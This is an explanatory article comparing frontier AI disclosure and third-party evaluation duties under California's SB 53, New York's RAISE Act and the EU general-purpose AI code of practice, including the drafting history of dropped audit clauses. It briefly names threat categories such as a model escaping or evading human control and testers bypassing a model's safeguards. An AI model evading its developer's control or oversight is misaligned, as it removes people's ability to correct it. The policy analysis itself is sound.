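# Frontier AI disclosure duties under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code of practice

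## Frontier models, safety frameworks and voluntary disclosure before the laws

Frontier AI disclosure duties require the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models to write down how they assess and limit severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The companies must then give these documents to the public, a government office, or both. The safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all set out such duties. All three build on documents that a few companies began to publish voluntarily in 2023. They differ on whether anyone outside the company checks the disclosures.

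### Training compute as a legal threshold

Lawmakers had to single out a handful of models from many thousands, and they did it mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers count the total in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. The similar abbreviation FLOPS measures a computer's speed in operations per second, and the two get confused even in careful work. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules, mistakenly describes the legal thresholds as operations per second.

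California and New York define a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or fragment of a word) of training text. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or roughly 10^26. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, presuming that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is a model "with systemic risk".

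Compute is a stand-in for capability, which nobody can measure before a model exists. California's SB 53 (2025) directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. The department must weigh whether a test is simple, whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute is a simple test that developers can apply in advance, since they choose the size of the model and the amount of data before a run begins. It is less easily verified, because outsiders can only estimate the figure when a developer keeps it private. CSIS traces the American thresholds to Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

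A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* raised this problem in the accompanying statement. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk rules, but warned that the 10^25 threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise it or consider measures other than compute. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The state laws add a revenue test and reserve most of their duties for "large" developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue.

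### Capability tests, safety frameworks and system cards

Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations to test whether a model could help cause severe harm. Some are sets of expert-level questions. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which people try to draw out harmful behaviour, or uplift studies, which compare how people perform a task with and without the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes how Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risk. The company ran uplift trials with novices, measured how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, an open set of biology problems. Low scores mean little unless the testers tried hard to get high ones, an effort called elicitation, because a determined attacker will do the same.

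A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out in advance what its evaluation results will mean. The state laws use the term "frontier AI framework", and the EU code uses "Safety and Security Framework". The developer usually starts with a threat model (a plausible route from the AI model to a catastrophe) and uses it to set a capability threshold. The framework then specifies evaluations that show whether a model is near the threshold, and the safeguards the developer must have in place if it is. For instance, one threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy is the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with a basic technical background. OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development.

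OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) is an example of this mechanism. In August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model, after a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments. OpenAI had itself written the threshold, run the evaluations and decided that the results might meet it.

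By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework. METR went through them for nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for model weights (the trained parameters) | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation of capabilities in tests | 7 |
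| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Accountability and oversight | 12 |
| A process for updates | 12 |

The table counts an element as present even if it is weak. All twelve frameworks have "accountability", for example, but this covers stated intentions to set up internal or external oversight. The value of every test result depends on elicitation, which is the least common element in the table. The frameworks of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA contain no capability thresholds.

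A system card (or model card) reports on one model after testing, while a framework sets out a company's plans across its models. Developers publish the card around the time of release to describe what the model is for, how they tested it and what they found. Both state laws build on this practice by requiring a "transparency report" on each new frontier model. A developer may meet the requirement by including the information in its system card.

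### The voluntary period

METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Anthropic (2023) released the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September, and OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework before governments and companies met in Seoul in May 2024 for the second international AI summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), the first edition of its survey, compared these three frameworks, the only ones then available.

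In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies jointly promised to publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. They would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable, explain how they had chosen them, and "in the extreme" not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. They would also tell the public how they were carrying out these commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, and would share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments. The commitment on outside checks was much weaker. Companies had to explain "how, if at all" outsiders took part in assessing their models' risks, the adequacy of their frameworks and their adherence to them,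 so a company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so.

Four more companies joined later. The deadline was the French summit in February 2025. METR's undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had still not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had produced a framework for on-device AI.

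Companies that published varied in what they reported. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, cited a review in which fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale harms such as biological or cyber terrorism. CSET added that almost no company had defined how much risk it would accept.

Published frameworks also changed. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026. Revision is reasonable in a young field, and the Seoul text allowed it if companies publicly explained their reasons. But it also meant that a company could loosen a promise it found inconvenient. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomed the candour of Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. GovAI argued that a company should admit its constraints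 rather than keep commitments it will not follow, but feared that competitors would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The legislatures of California and New York both cited this uneven record as their reason to act. In its findings, California's legislature credits the major developers with making frameworks an industry best practice, but states that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the current text of the RAISE Act, repeats the passage almost word for word. Both legislatures call for disclosure that is "mandatory, standardized, and objective". Neither passage addresses whether the published accounts were accurate or who could check them.

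Companies have kept their voluntary frameworks and written new documents for the regulators. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and describes the framework as largely an evolution of practices it had followed for years. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to cover the California law and the EU code. Its Preparedness Framework remains in place and includes internal practices that go beyond the legal requirements.

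### Publication, filing, evaluation and audit

People use "transparency" and "third-party oversight" loosely for four different activities, and a company can do any one of them without the others.

The state laws require large developers to post their frameworks and transparency reports on their websites. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe and justify the redactions. Journalists, researchers and competitors can then compare a company's promises with the conduct they can see from outside.

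Large developers in California must file confidential summaries with the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The EU code relies more heavily on confidential filings. Its signatories give the AI Office a detailed Model Report on each covered model, and publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The regulator may therefore learn far more from these reports than the public does, but their usefulness depends on whether its staff have the time and skill to question them.

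An external evaluation, a test of a model by people independent of its developer, can show that the model is more dangerous than the developer believed. The EU code expects signatories to engage outside evaluators for new models, except those that are similarly safe to an earlier model or safer. Under the state laws, a developer need only disclose the extent to which such evaluators were involved.

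A compliance audit examines whether a developer followed the law and its own framework, which requires internal records more than access to the model. A company could therefore pass an audit even if its model was dangerous, or fail one even if its model did well in outside tests. Neither California nor New York requires an audit, and the final versions of both bills left out earlier proposals for outside checks. Illinois has since enacted a requirement that begins in 2028, but commentators disagree about what it requires. CSIS counts the Illinois law among those that make third-party evaluation of models compulsory, while METR reads the same provision as a procedural audit because the statute does not require the auditor to assess whether a model is safe. The statutory phrase that METR quotes, an "audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", supports its reading.

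### The three regimes

The EU's duties come from the AI Act, which requires every provider of a model with systemic risk on the EU market to evaluate its models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep its models secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign the code can show compliance with the Act by adhering to it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the signatories, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show the Commission by other adequate means that it meets the same duties. For the first year the AI Office relied on what the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to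 AI Act obligations* (2026) calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. Its powers to demand information, obtain access to models and impose fines began on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed the Act's rules on "high-risk" AI systems but did not change that date.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a binding statute that took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Office of Governor Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025), a year after vetoing a stricter bill by the same senator. The law centres on "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident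 must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is also binding law, but applies only from 1 January 2027. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing changes with the legislature. In a memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) dates her signature of the amendments to 27 March 2026. The amendments replaced the original article with text that follows SB 53 closely, often clause for clause, and created an office in the Department of Financial Services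 to administer it. Descriptions of the RAISE Act from before that spring often cover provisions that will never take effect.

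## How proposals for outside checks fared in drafting, 2024 to March 2026

Between August 2024 and July 2025, legislators in California and New York wrote a duty to hire an outside auditor into three frontier AI bills, but the duty did not become law in either state. The drafters of the EU code kept a requirement for outsiders to test models before release, though they reduced its scope. These decisions, most of them made within about six months in 2025, determined how much of a developer's own account anyone else has to check.

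### SB 1047 and the first audit duty

California's first frontier AI bill was SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener wrote and both houses passed in late August 2024. The version sent to the governor, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), mainly covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have required developers of these models to hire a third-party auditor every year from 1 January 2026.

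The bill gave the auditor access to unredacted documents and required a state agency to write audit rules. The audit report had to assess the developer's steps to comply, list any violations and recommend improvements. It also had to assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had the power to ensure it. The lead auditor had to sign the report. The developer would then publish a redacted copy, and the Attorney General could ask for the full one. Auditors who broke the rules intentionally or recklessly faced penalties of up to $10 million in total for related violations.

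The bill's compliance audit would also have involved judgments about safety. The rules under audit included a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. An auditor could hardly check compliance with that ban without judging whether the model was safe enough to release. Two other provisions would have made the audit easier. The bill required developers to write their safety protocols (its name for safety frameworks) objectively enough for a third party to tell whether the developer had followed them, and to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests.

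Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing on 16 July 2025, reprints long passages of his veto message. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules with a firmer basis in evidence, but agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face enforceable consequences. The audit duty fell with the rest of the bill, though in the reprinted passages Newsom does not criticise audits or suggest that they were a reason for the veto.

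### New York's audit clause and its removal

New York legislators took up the idea six months later. As introduced in March 2025, the RAISE Act (Assembly bill A6453) closely copied SB 1047's audit clause. It required large developers to retain a third party every year "to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the act's main section. As in the California bill, that section banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The required contents of the audit report also matched California's almost item by item, and the rules on publishing a redacted copy were much the same.

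The New York version differed in its timing and in its rules for auditors. The audit duty would have begun 90 days after enactment, when the law took effect, or 90 days after a company first qualified as a large developer. The bill required auditors to follow "best practices" but did not require any agency to define them. Developers would also have had to report their total spending on training compute with each audit report, and the maximum fine would have been a percentage of that spending.

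The legislature passed the act in June without the audit clause. The amended print, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), gives no reason for removing it. The amendments also removed a less conspicuous requirement that a safety protocol be specific enough for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. The amended print required only that the protocol "enable the large developer or third party to comply" with the act, a standard a developer could meet with a document too vague for anyone to check.

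The only remaining provision for outside checking required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, and to keep the records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. But the act gave no third party a right to see those records. The Attorney General and the state's homeland security division could demand the protocol itself.

In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrongly stated that the RAISE Act, which had by then passed, required independent audits. It called this arguably the most significant difference from California's new bill. New York had dropped the audits before passing the bill, but the committee's analysis seems to describe an intermediate print. Its footnote links to "amendment A", and it mentions fines of up to $10 million and $30 million together with a separate penalty for violating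 whistleblower protections. The bill as introduced had no such fixed fines, and the amended Senate print had no whistleblower section. If the committee read the intermediate print correctly, audits survived in New York until the last round of amendments.

### The working group's case for third-party assessment

After his veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out on 17 June 2025. Supporters and opponents of the next bill both quoted it as an authority.

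The report treated transparency as the foundation for understanding how developers manage risk. It drew a parallel with the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid it. But it also argued that transparency was not enough. In the passages that the committee's July analysis quotes, the working group reasoned that a developer can only disclose what it knows, and that developers alone could not fully understand such a complex and quickly adopted technology, especially its risks. It concluded that third-party assessment was "essential" for building a fuller body of evidence and for giving developers an incentive to make their models safer.

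The working group distinguished three kinds of assessor. First parties are the developers themselves, second parties are contractors they hire, and third parties have no commercial or contractual ties to them. The group saw three advantages in third parties. Thousands of people are willing to test models, far more than any company employs or contracts. Their backgrounds are more varied, so they are more likely to notice what a developer has overlooked, and they are independent. As a historical example, the group cited the energy industry, whose internal simulations had predicted serious and possibly irreversible harm. It argued that stronger outside assessment could have given policymakers sound evidence in time to limit the damage.

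They also described benefits for companies. A developer that could show verified compliance with good practice might reduce its exposure to lawsuits. They expected a "race to the top" if outsiders verified every company's disclosures, because a company that cut corners would stand out. They suggested that states could use the expertise of federal AI institutions to run standardised evaluations.

Most of this reasoning supports external evaluation more strongly than it supports a compliance audit. An auditor whom the developer selects and pays is closer to what the report calls a second party than to a third party, and an auditor who compares conduct with a written protocol may never examine the model itself. The committee nevertheless presented a compliance audit as a way to carry out the report's recommendations.

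### An audit duty for 2030, added in July and removed in September

Wiener's new bill, SB 53, relied on transparency. The version of 8 July 2025 required detailed disclosures about outside assessments but no audit. In its safety protocol, a large developer had to describe how it would use third parties and how far outsiders could reproduce its risk assessments. With each new model, it had to publish the results of any risk assessment by a contracted third party. It also had to state how much access the assessor had before release and for how long, whether the assessor was independent, and any limits it had placed on the assessor's work or freedom to discuss that work with the public or officials.

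At the hearing on 16 July, Wiener agreed to add annual audits from 1 January 2030. The committee cited the working group's report and New York's supposed audit requirement in support. The new clause was narrower than its two predecessors, as the comparison below shows.

| | SB 1047, August 2024 | RAISE Act as introduced, March 2025 | SB 53, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audits | From January 2026 | From the date the law took effect | From January 2030 |
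| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the bill's safety duties | Compliance with the bill's safety duties | Compliance with the developer's own protocol, and whether the protocol is clear enough to check |
| What the Attorney General receives | A redacted report, and the full report on request | A redacted report, and the full report on request | A high-level summary within 30 days |
| What the public sees | A redacted report | A redacted report | Anonymised information in an annual state report |

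SB 53 set no limit on acceptable risk, so the auditor would have had no external safety standard to apply. A developer with a weak protocol could have passed every year by following it. One useful innovation was that the clause required the auditor to report any part of the protocol too unclear to show whether the developer had complied, which would have discouraged companies from making vague promises. The clause also required the audit team to include at least one person with expertise in corporate compliance and at least one with technical expertise in AI safety. It gave the team access to everything the developer had produced to comply with the act and to other materials reasonably necessary for the audit.

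The clause lasted less than two months. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025) and dated 11 September, lists later amendments that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", starting with the removal of the audit duty. The analysis does not identify who objected to audits or what their argument was. It reprints parts of a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, but the complaints in those parts concern the revenue threshold, trade secrets, whistleblowers and fines.

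The same amendments weakened outside checks in other ways. The July text had protected contractors who reported dangers or violations, and barred developers from using contracts to stop outside assessors from alerting the Attorney General. The September text covered only employees, which left outside red-teamers and auditors without the bill's whistleblower protections, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out. The amendments also removed the duty to disclose an assessor's independence, access and restrictions.

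### The arguments over audits

The best-documented objection was that there were too few qualified auditors. People who commented on the working group's draft in March 2025 described third-party evaluation as immature and doubted that it could grow quickly enough. Critics of other California bills on AI auditing had raised the same concern. In its July analysis, the committee answered that an audit requirement would help create the missing market, and that governments should encourage markets that serve the public when commercial demand does not. Starting in 2030 would give auditors four years to prepare. The committee also rejected waiting for a catastrophe to prove the need, arguing that earlier audits might have changed the course of the climate crisis.

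Delaying audits until 2030 is a good answer to the shortage of auditors. SB 1047's audits would have begun 16 months after the legislature passed the bill, when the shortage would have been a serious problem. The supply of auditors in 2030 is harder to predict, but the legislature would have had several sessions to postpone the duty if there were still too few auditors.

The same commenters complained that evaluation standards and a sound science of measurement were lacking. That makes it hard to establish how dangerous a model is, but it matters less to an auditor checking whether a company ran the tests and applied the safeguards it promised. The working group noted that people sometimes used "audit" to mean any third-party evaluation, and objections that were mostly about testing models carried over to the July clause. Some uncertainty would have remained, because the clause's standard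 was whether a developer had "substantially complied" and it did not say who would define that. The commenters' third complaint, that evaluators struggled to get access to models, supports a legal duty, because a statute can require a company to open its records.

Opponents also objected to costs, though mostly those of the bill as a whole. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, argued that the safety protocols would divert money and staff from innovation, especially at startups. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition warned of "substantial compliance costs". Both were responding to the version of 8 July, before the committee added audits. The July amendments partly addressed this concern by exempting companies with annual revenue of $100 million or less. The September amendments raised the figure to $500 million, and the cost of an annual audit is a weak objection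 for companies above that threshold.

Secrecy was a more persistent theme. The coalition compared publishing detailed cybersecurity practices to a bank posting a plan of its security cameras online. In September it added that the state might fail to protect the confidential summaries it received. An audit can partly avoid the risks of both publication and government filing by letting one outsider read sensitive documents under a duty of confidence. The July clause did much to accommodate secrecy. The developer kept the audit report, and the summary sent to the Attorney General was exempt from public records law. Even so, every auditor would be another organisation holding valuable secrets, which is a reason to require good security from auditors as well.

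The committee's main argument in favour was about incentives. Just as a teacher would not expect complete honesty from students grading their own exams, it reasoned, the public should not expect it from every developer assessing itself without independent oversight. Anthropic supported the September version but took a different view of verification. In a letter reprinted in the September analysis, the company argued that SB 53 carried out the working group's principle of "trust but verify" through disclosure requirements. Disclosure makes some checking possible, but outsiders cannot confirm what happened in tests that only the company saw. The working group wanted third parties to fill that gap.

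### What the state laws kept

The September text of SB 53 became law with two provisions on third parties. According to the committee's September analysis, a large developer's framework must describe how it approaches "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and the effectiveness of its safeguards. The transparency report on each new model must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in the risk assessments. The March 2026 text of New York's RAISE Act requires the same kind of disclosure.

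A developer that involved no outsiders would very probably still comply with the transparency report requirement if it reported that, because the provision sets no minimum for their involvement.

The framework provision is less certain. A strict reader could argue that a company cannot describe its approach to "using third parties" unless it uses some. The same list requires developers to describe their cybersecurity practices, and answering "none" there would likewise look like a failure to comply. But the committee's account of the bill favours the looser reading. The committee says that SB 53 sets no particular standards for these disclosures and that developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company can simply state that it does not use third parties, an answer the Seoul commitments of 2024 also allowed.

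An answer of "none" could still break the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements if it were untrue. It would also be evidence of a breach if the company had promised external testing in its framework, because large developers must comply with their own frameworks. That requirement makes voluntary promises binding, but it also gives cautious companies a reason to promise little. The abandoned audit clause would have partly offset that incentive by exposing unclear commitments.

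A developer that used outside evaluators can also disclose less than the July text would have required. The law does not specifically require the developer to say whether an evaluator was independent, how long it had with the model, or whether it was free to publish. A few days of restricted access and several weeks of full access both count as involvement, and readers can tell them apart only if the developer's summary includes those details.

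### From the third draft to the final EU code

In the same months, independent chairs were drafting the EU code in several rounds, with comments from companies, civil society and governments. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) devoted one of its 16 commitments on systemic risk to "independent external assessors". Before placing a model on the market, signatories would obtain "independent external systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", unless the model could be deemed "sufficiently safe". After release, they would help outsiders carry out more exploratory assessments.

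The final version of July 2025 has ten commitments, none specifically about outsiders. The duty to arrange external testing before release moved to an appendix, and access after release became part of a measure on monitoring. Both duties still bind signatories, since the commitments refer to them. But the testing duty became narrower. The draft called for outside assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations, whereas the final code calls only for outside model evaluations. The developer is responsible for the remaining steps, such as working out how a capability could lead to harm, estimating the probability of that harm and deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

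If an external evaluator found that a model could complete most steps of a simulated cyberattack, under the draft an independent assessor would also have considered what that result meant for the overall risk. Under the final code, the developer may draw its own conclusion, but it must explain to the AI Office whether and how the external findings influenced its decision. In their statement on the European Commission's final chapter, the chairs and vice-chairs mention "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints, but they do not connect either to external assessment.

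### When the EU code requires an external evaluator

Appendix 3.5 of the final code requires a signatory to have qualified independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests, unless one of two exceptions applies. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The second covers a signatory that cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. That signatory must treat the missing evidence as an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

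This second exception deals with the shortage of evaluators that commenters had described in California. The Californian legislature removed its duty, while the EU drafters kept theirs but excused developers who had made a genuine attempt to meet it. The exception's weakness is that the developer sets the terms it offers evaluators, so a call with low pay, short deadlines or strict limits on publication could fail even if experts were available. As a partial safeguard, the code requires a developer that used no external evaluator to justify in its Model Report to the AI Office how it met the conditions for an exception.

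The first exception depends on a two-step comparison set out in Appendix 2. The developer first chooses a "safe reference model", which must either have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025 or have since gone through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a Model Report to the AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards. Under the European Commission's text, a developer counts as having this knowledge of its own models. For another company's model, it would need access to all the information required for a full assessment, including the model's parameters, so in practice most developers will have to compare a new model with one of their own.

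The second step is to show that the new model is no more dangerous than the reference. The developer must not foresee any materially different route to harm. The new model must not score more than negligibly higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks. And the developer must know of no change in the model or its safeguards likely to increase the risk.

Developers apply this test to one risk at a time. The code names four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If a new model were much better than its predecessor at finding software vulnerabilities but no better at biology, it would need external testing for cyberattacks, but the developer could claim the exception for biological weapons. A model that advances the state of the art in every area should fail the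 test for most risks, so the exception mainly benefits smaller models and minor updates.

The choice of reference models leaves a gap, because a developer could release a similar successor without external testing even if no outsider had tested the reference model. Models released before July 2025 need not have gone through the code's assessment or any outside testing to qualify as reference models. A later model can also qualify if its developer looked for an evaluator and found none, provided the rest of the assessment was complete. The comparison limits how far capabilities can rise over a series of such releases, but it depends on the developer's own benchmark results and its own judgement of what it can foresee.

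The code defines independence more fully than any of the American audit clauses did. An evaluator may have "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory" or its subsidiaries and associates. It must also be free from the signatory's control in reaching its conclusions, with contractual safeguards and suitable policies on conflicts of interest. The reference to contracts suggests that an evaluator can accept a fee, but the definition gives no percentage or other test for when payment becomes dependence. This makes it harder to classify a small organisation that earns much of its income from one developer and so might not be free to deliver an unwelcome result.

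Evaluators also need enough time, and the code's appendices say that at least 20 business days indicates adequate time for most risks and methods of evaluation. This is guidance, so a developer can argue that a simpler test needs less. The developer must describe in the Model Report what access and resources the external evaluators received, or arrange for them to give this information to the AI Office directly. The second option allows an evaluator to report in its own words that it had too little time. Developers must also attach any available reports by these evaluators, within the limits of confidentiality, and the evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings.

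### Free access after release

Measure 3.5 of the code also lets outsiders test a model once it is on the market. Signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version available, including its chain of thought (a written record of intermediate reasoning) if it produces one. Evaluators must also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as one trained to be helpful without learning to refuse dangerous requests. Testing this version shows what a model could do if an attacker removed or bypassed its protections. The duty does not apply to a risk for which the model is similarly safe or safer.

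This resembles the working group's idea of large-scale independent testing more than anything in the state laws. Evaluators can apply for access, and signatories must publish suitable criteria for judging the applications. Under the European Commission's text, a signatory may use evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and may not train its models on the test data without the evaluators' express permission. It also may not retaliate, by legal or technical means, against evaluators who publish their findings, as long as they do not disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat.

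Evaluators must also follow the signatory's procedure for reporting vulnerabilities, which can delay publication. The limit is normally 30 business days after the signatory learns of the findings. Longer delays are allowed only in exceptional cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk. The signatory still decides how many evaluators are adequate, writes the selection criteria and chooses among the applicants. The measure covers the cost of access but does not require the signatory to pay evaluators for their work, so they may need other funding.

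## The European code of July 2025: reports to the AI Office and summaries for the public

Signatories of the EU code give the AI Office their safety frameworks and Model Reports. The public may receive summaries of these documents or may receive nothing. The code asks for the frameworks and reports so that companies can show they comply with Article 55 of the AI Act, which states their duties in very general terms.

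### Article 55 and the code's legal status

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but CSET pointed out in July 2025 that the Act leaves it unclear what this means in practice. The code sets out the steps. Under Article 55, as reproduced online by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a developer may rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

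A company that meets a harmonised standard gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities initially assume it complies with the duties the standard covers. The Act grants this presumption only for standards, although CSET credited the code with it too. According to the code's objectives, which Zacherl reproduces in an unofficial online edition, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. In principle, the Commission could therefore find that a signatory had followed the code and still broken the Act.

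That outcome is unlikely, because the European Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories also gain predictability, because the Commission promised in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) to focus enforcement on whether they adhere to the code. If a company does not carry out every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office will not necessarily treat this as a breach and will offer to help, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

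By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole code, and xAI as a signatory of the safety chapter alone. The Commission describes that chapter as relevant only to a small number of companies with the most advanced models, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to its reach. Many signatories, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, are not known for frontier models. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list.

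According to the European Commission, a company that does not sign the code must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance with a gap analysis comparing them with the code's.

Meta does not have to follow the code's formats or deadlines, but it is less certain what will satisfy the Commission. If it released a model without any external evaluation, it would have to persuade the Commission that its internal tests were adequate, whereas a signatory could rely on one of the code's two exceptions.

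### Which models the duties cover

According to the European Commission, the AI Act's systemic-risk category covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens of text would just cross that threshold.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the threshold or the developer expects it to, according to the trade publication PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The notification must include the estimated compute and how the developer calculated it. The developer can also contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risks. If the Commission agrees that it does not, the model is exempt.

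The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold matters more as training becomes more efficient, because a developer might match the leading models with less compute. To keep the duties from spreading to ordinary models, the code's chairs asked the Commission for a "rapid and reliable" way to contest the presumption and for a public statement that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to frontier models.

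The Commission has published guidelines on how it applies these rules, and it bases its enforcement on them. They are not legally binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

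### The framework: tiers, forecasts and a yearly assessment

Measure 1.1 of the code requires a signatory to approve its Safety and Security Framework internally no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of a covered model, and no later than two weeks before releasing the model. Under Measure 1.4, the signatory then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The AI Office should therefore have a company's first framework at least a week before the first covered release.

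The framework centers on risk tiers, the code's version of capability thresholds. For each of the four risks that every signatory must consider, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. The company also describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and justifies why this system keeps the risk acceptable. For other systemic risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

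OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, defines such tiers for cyberattacks. A Tier 1 model offers help comparable to public resources or assists with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

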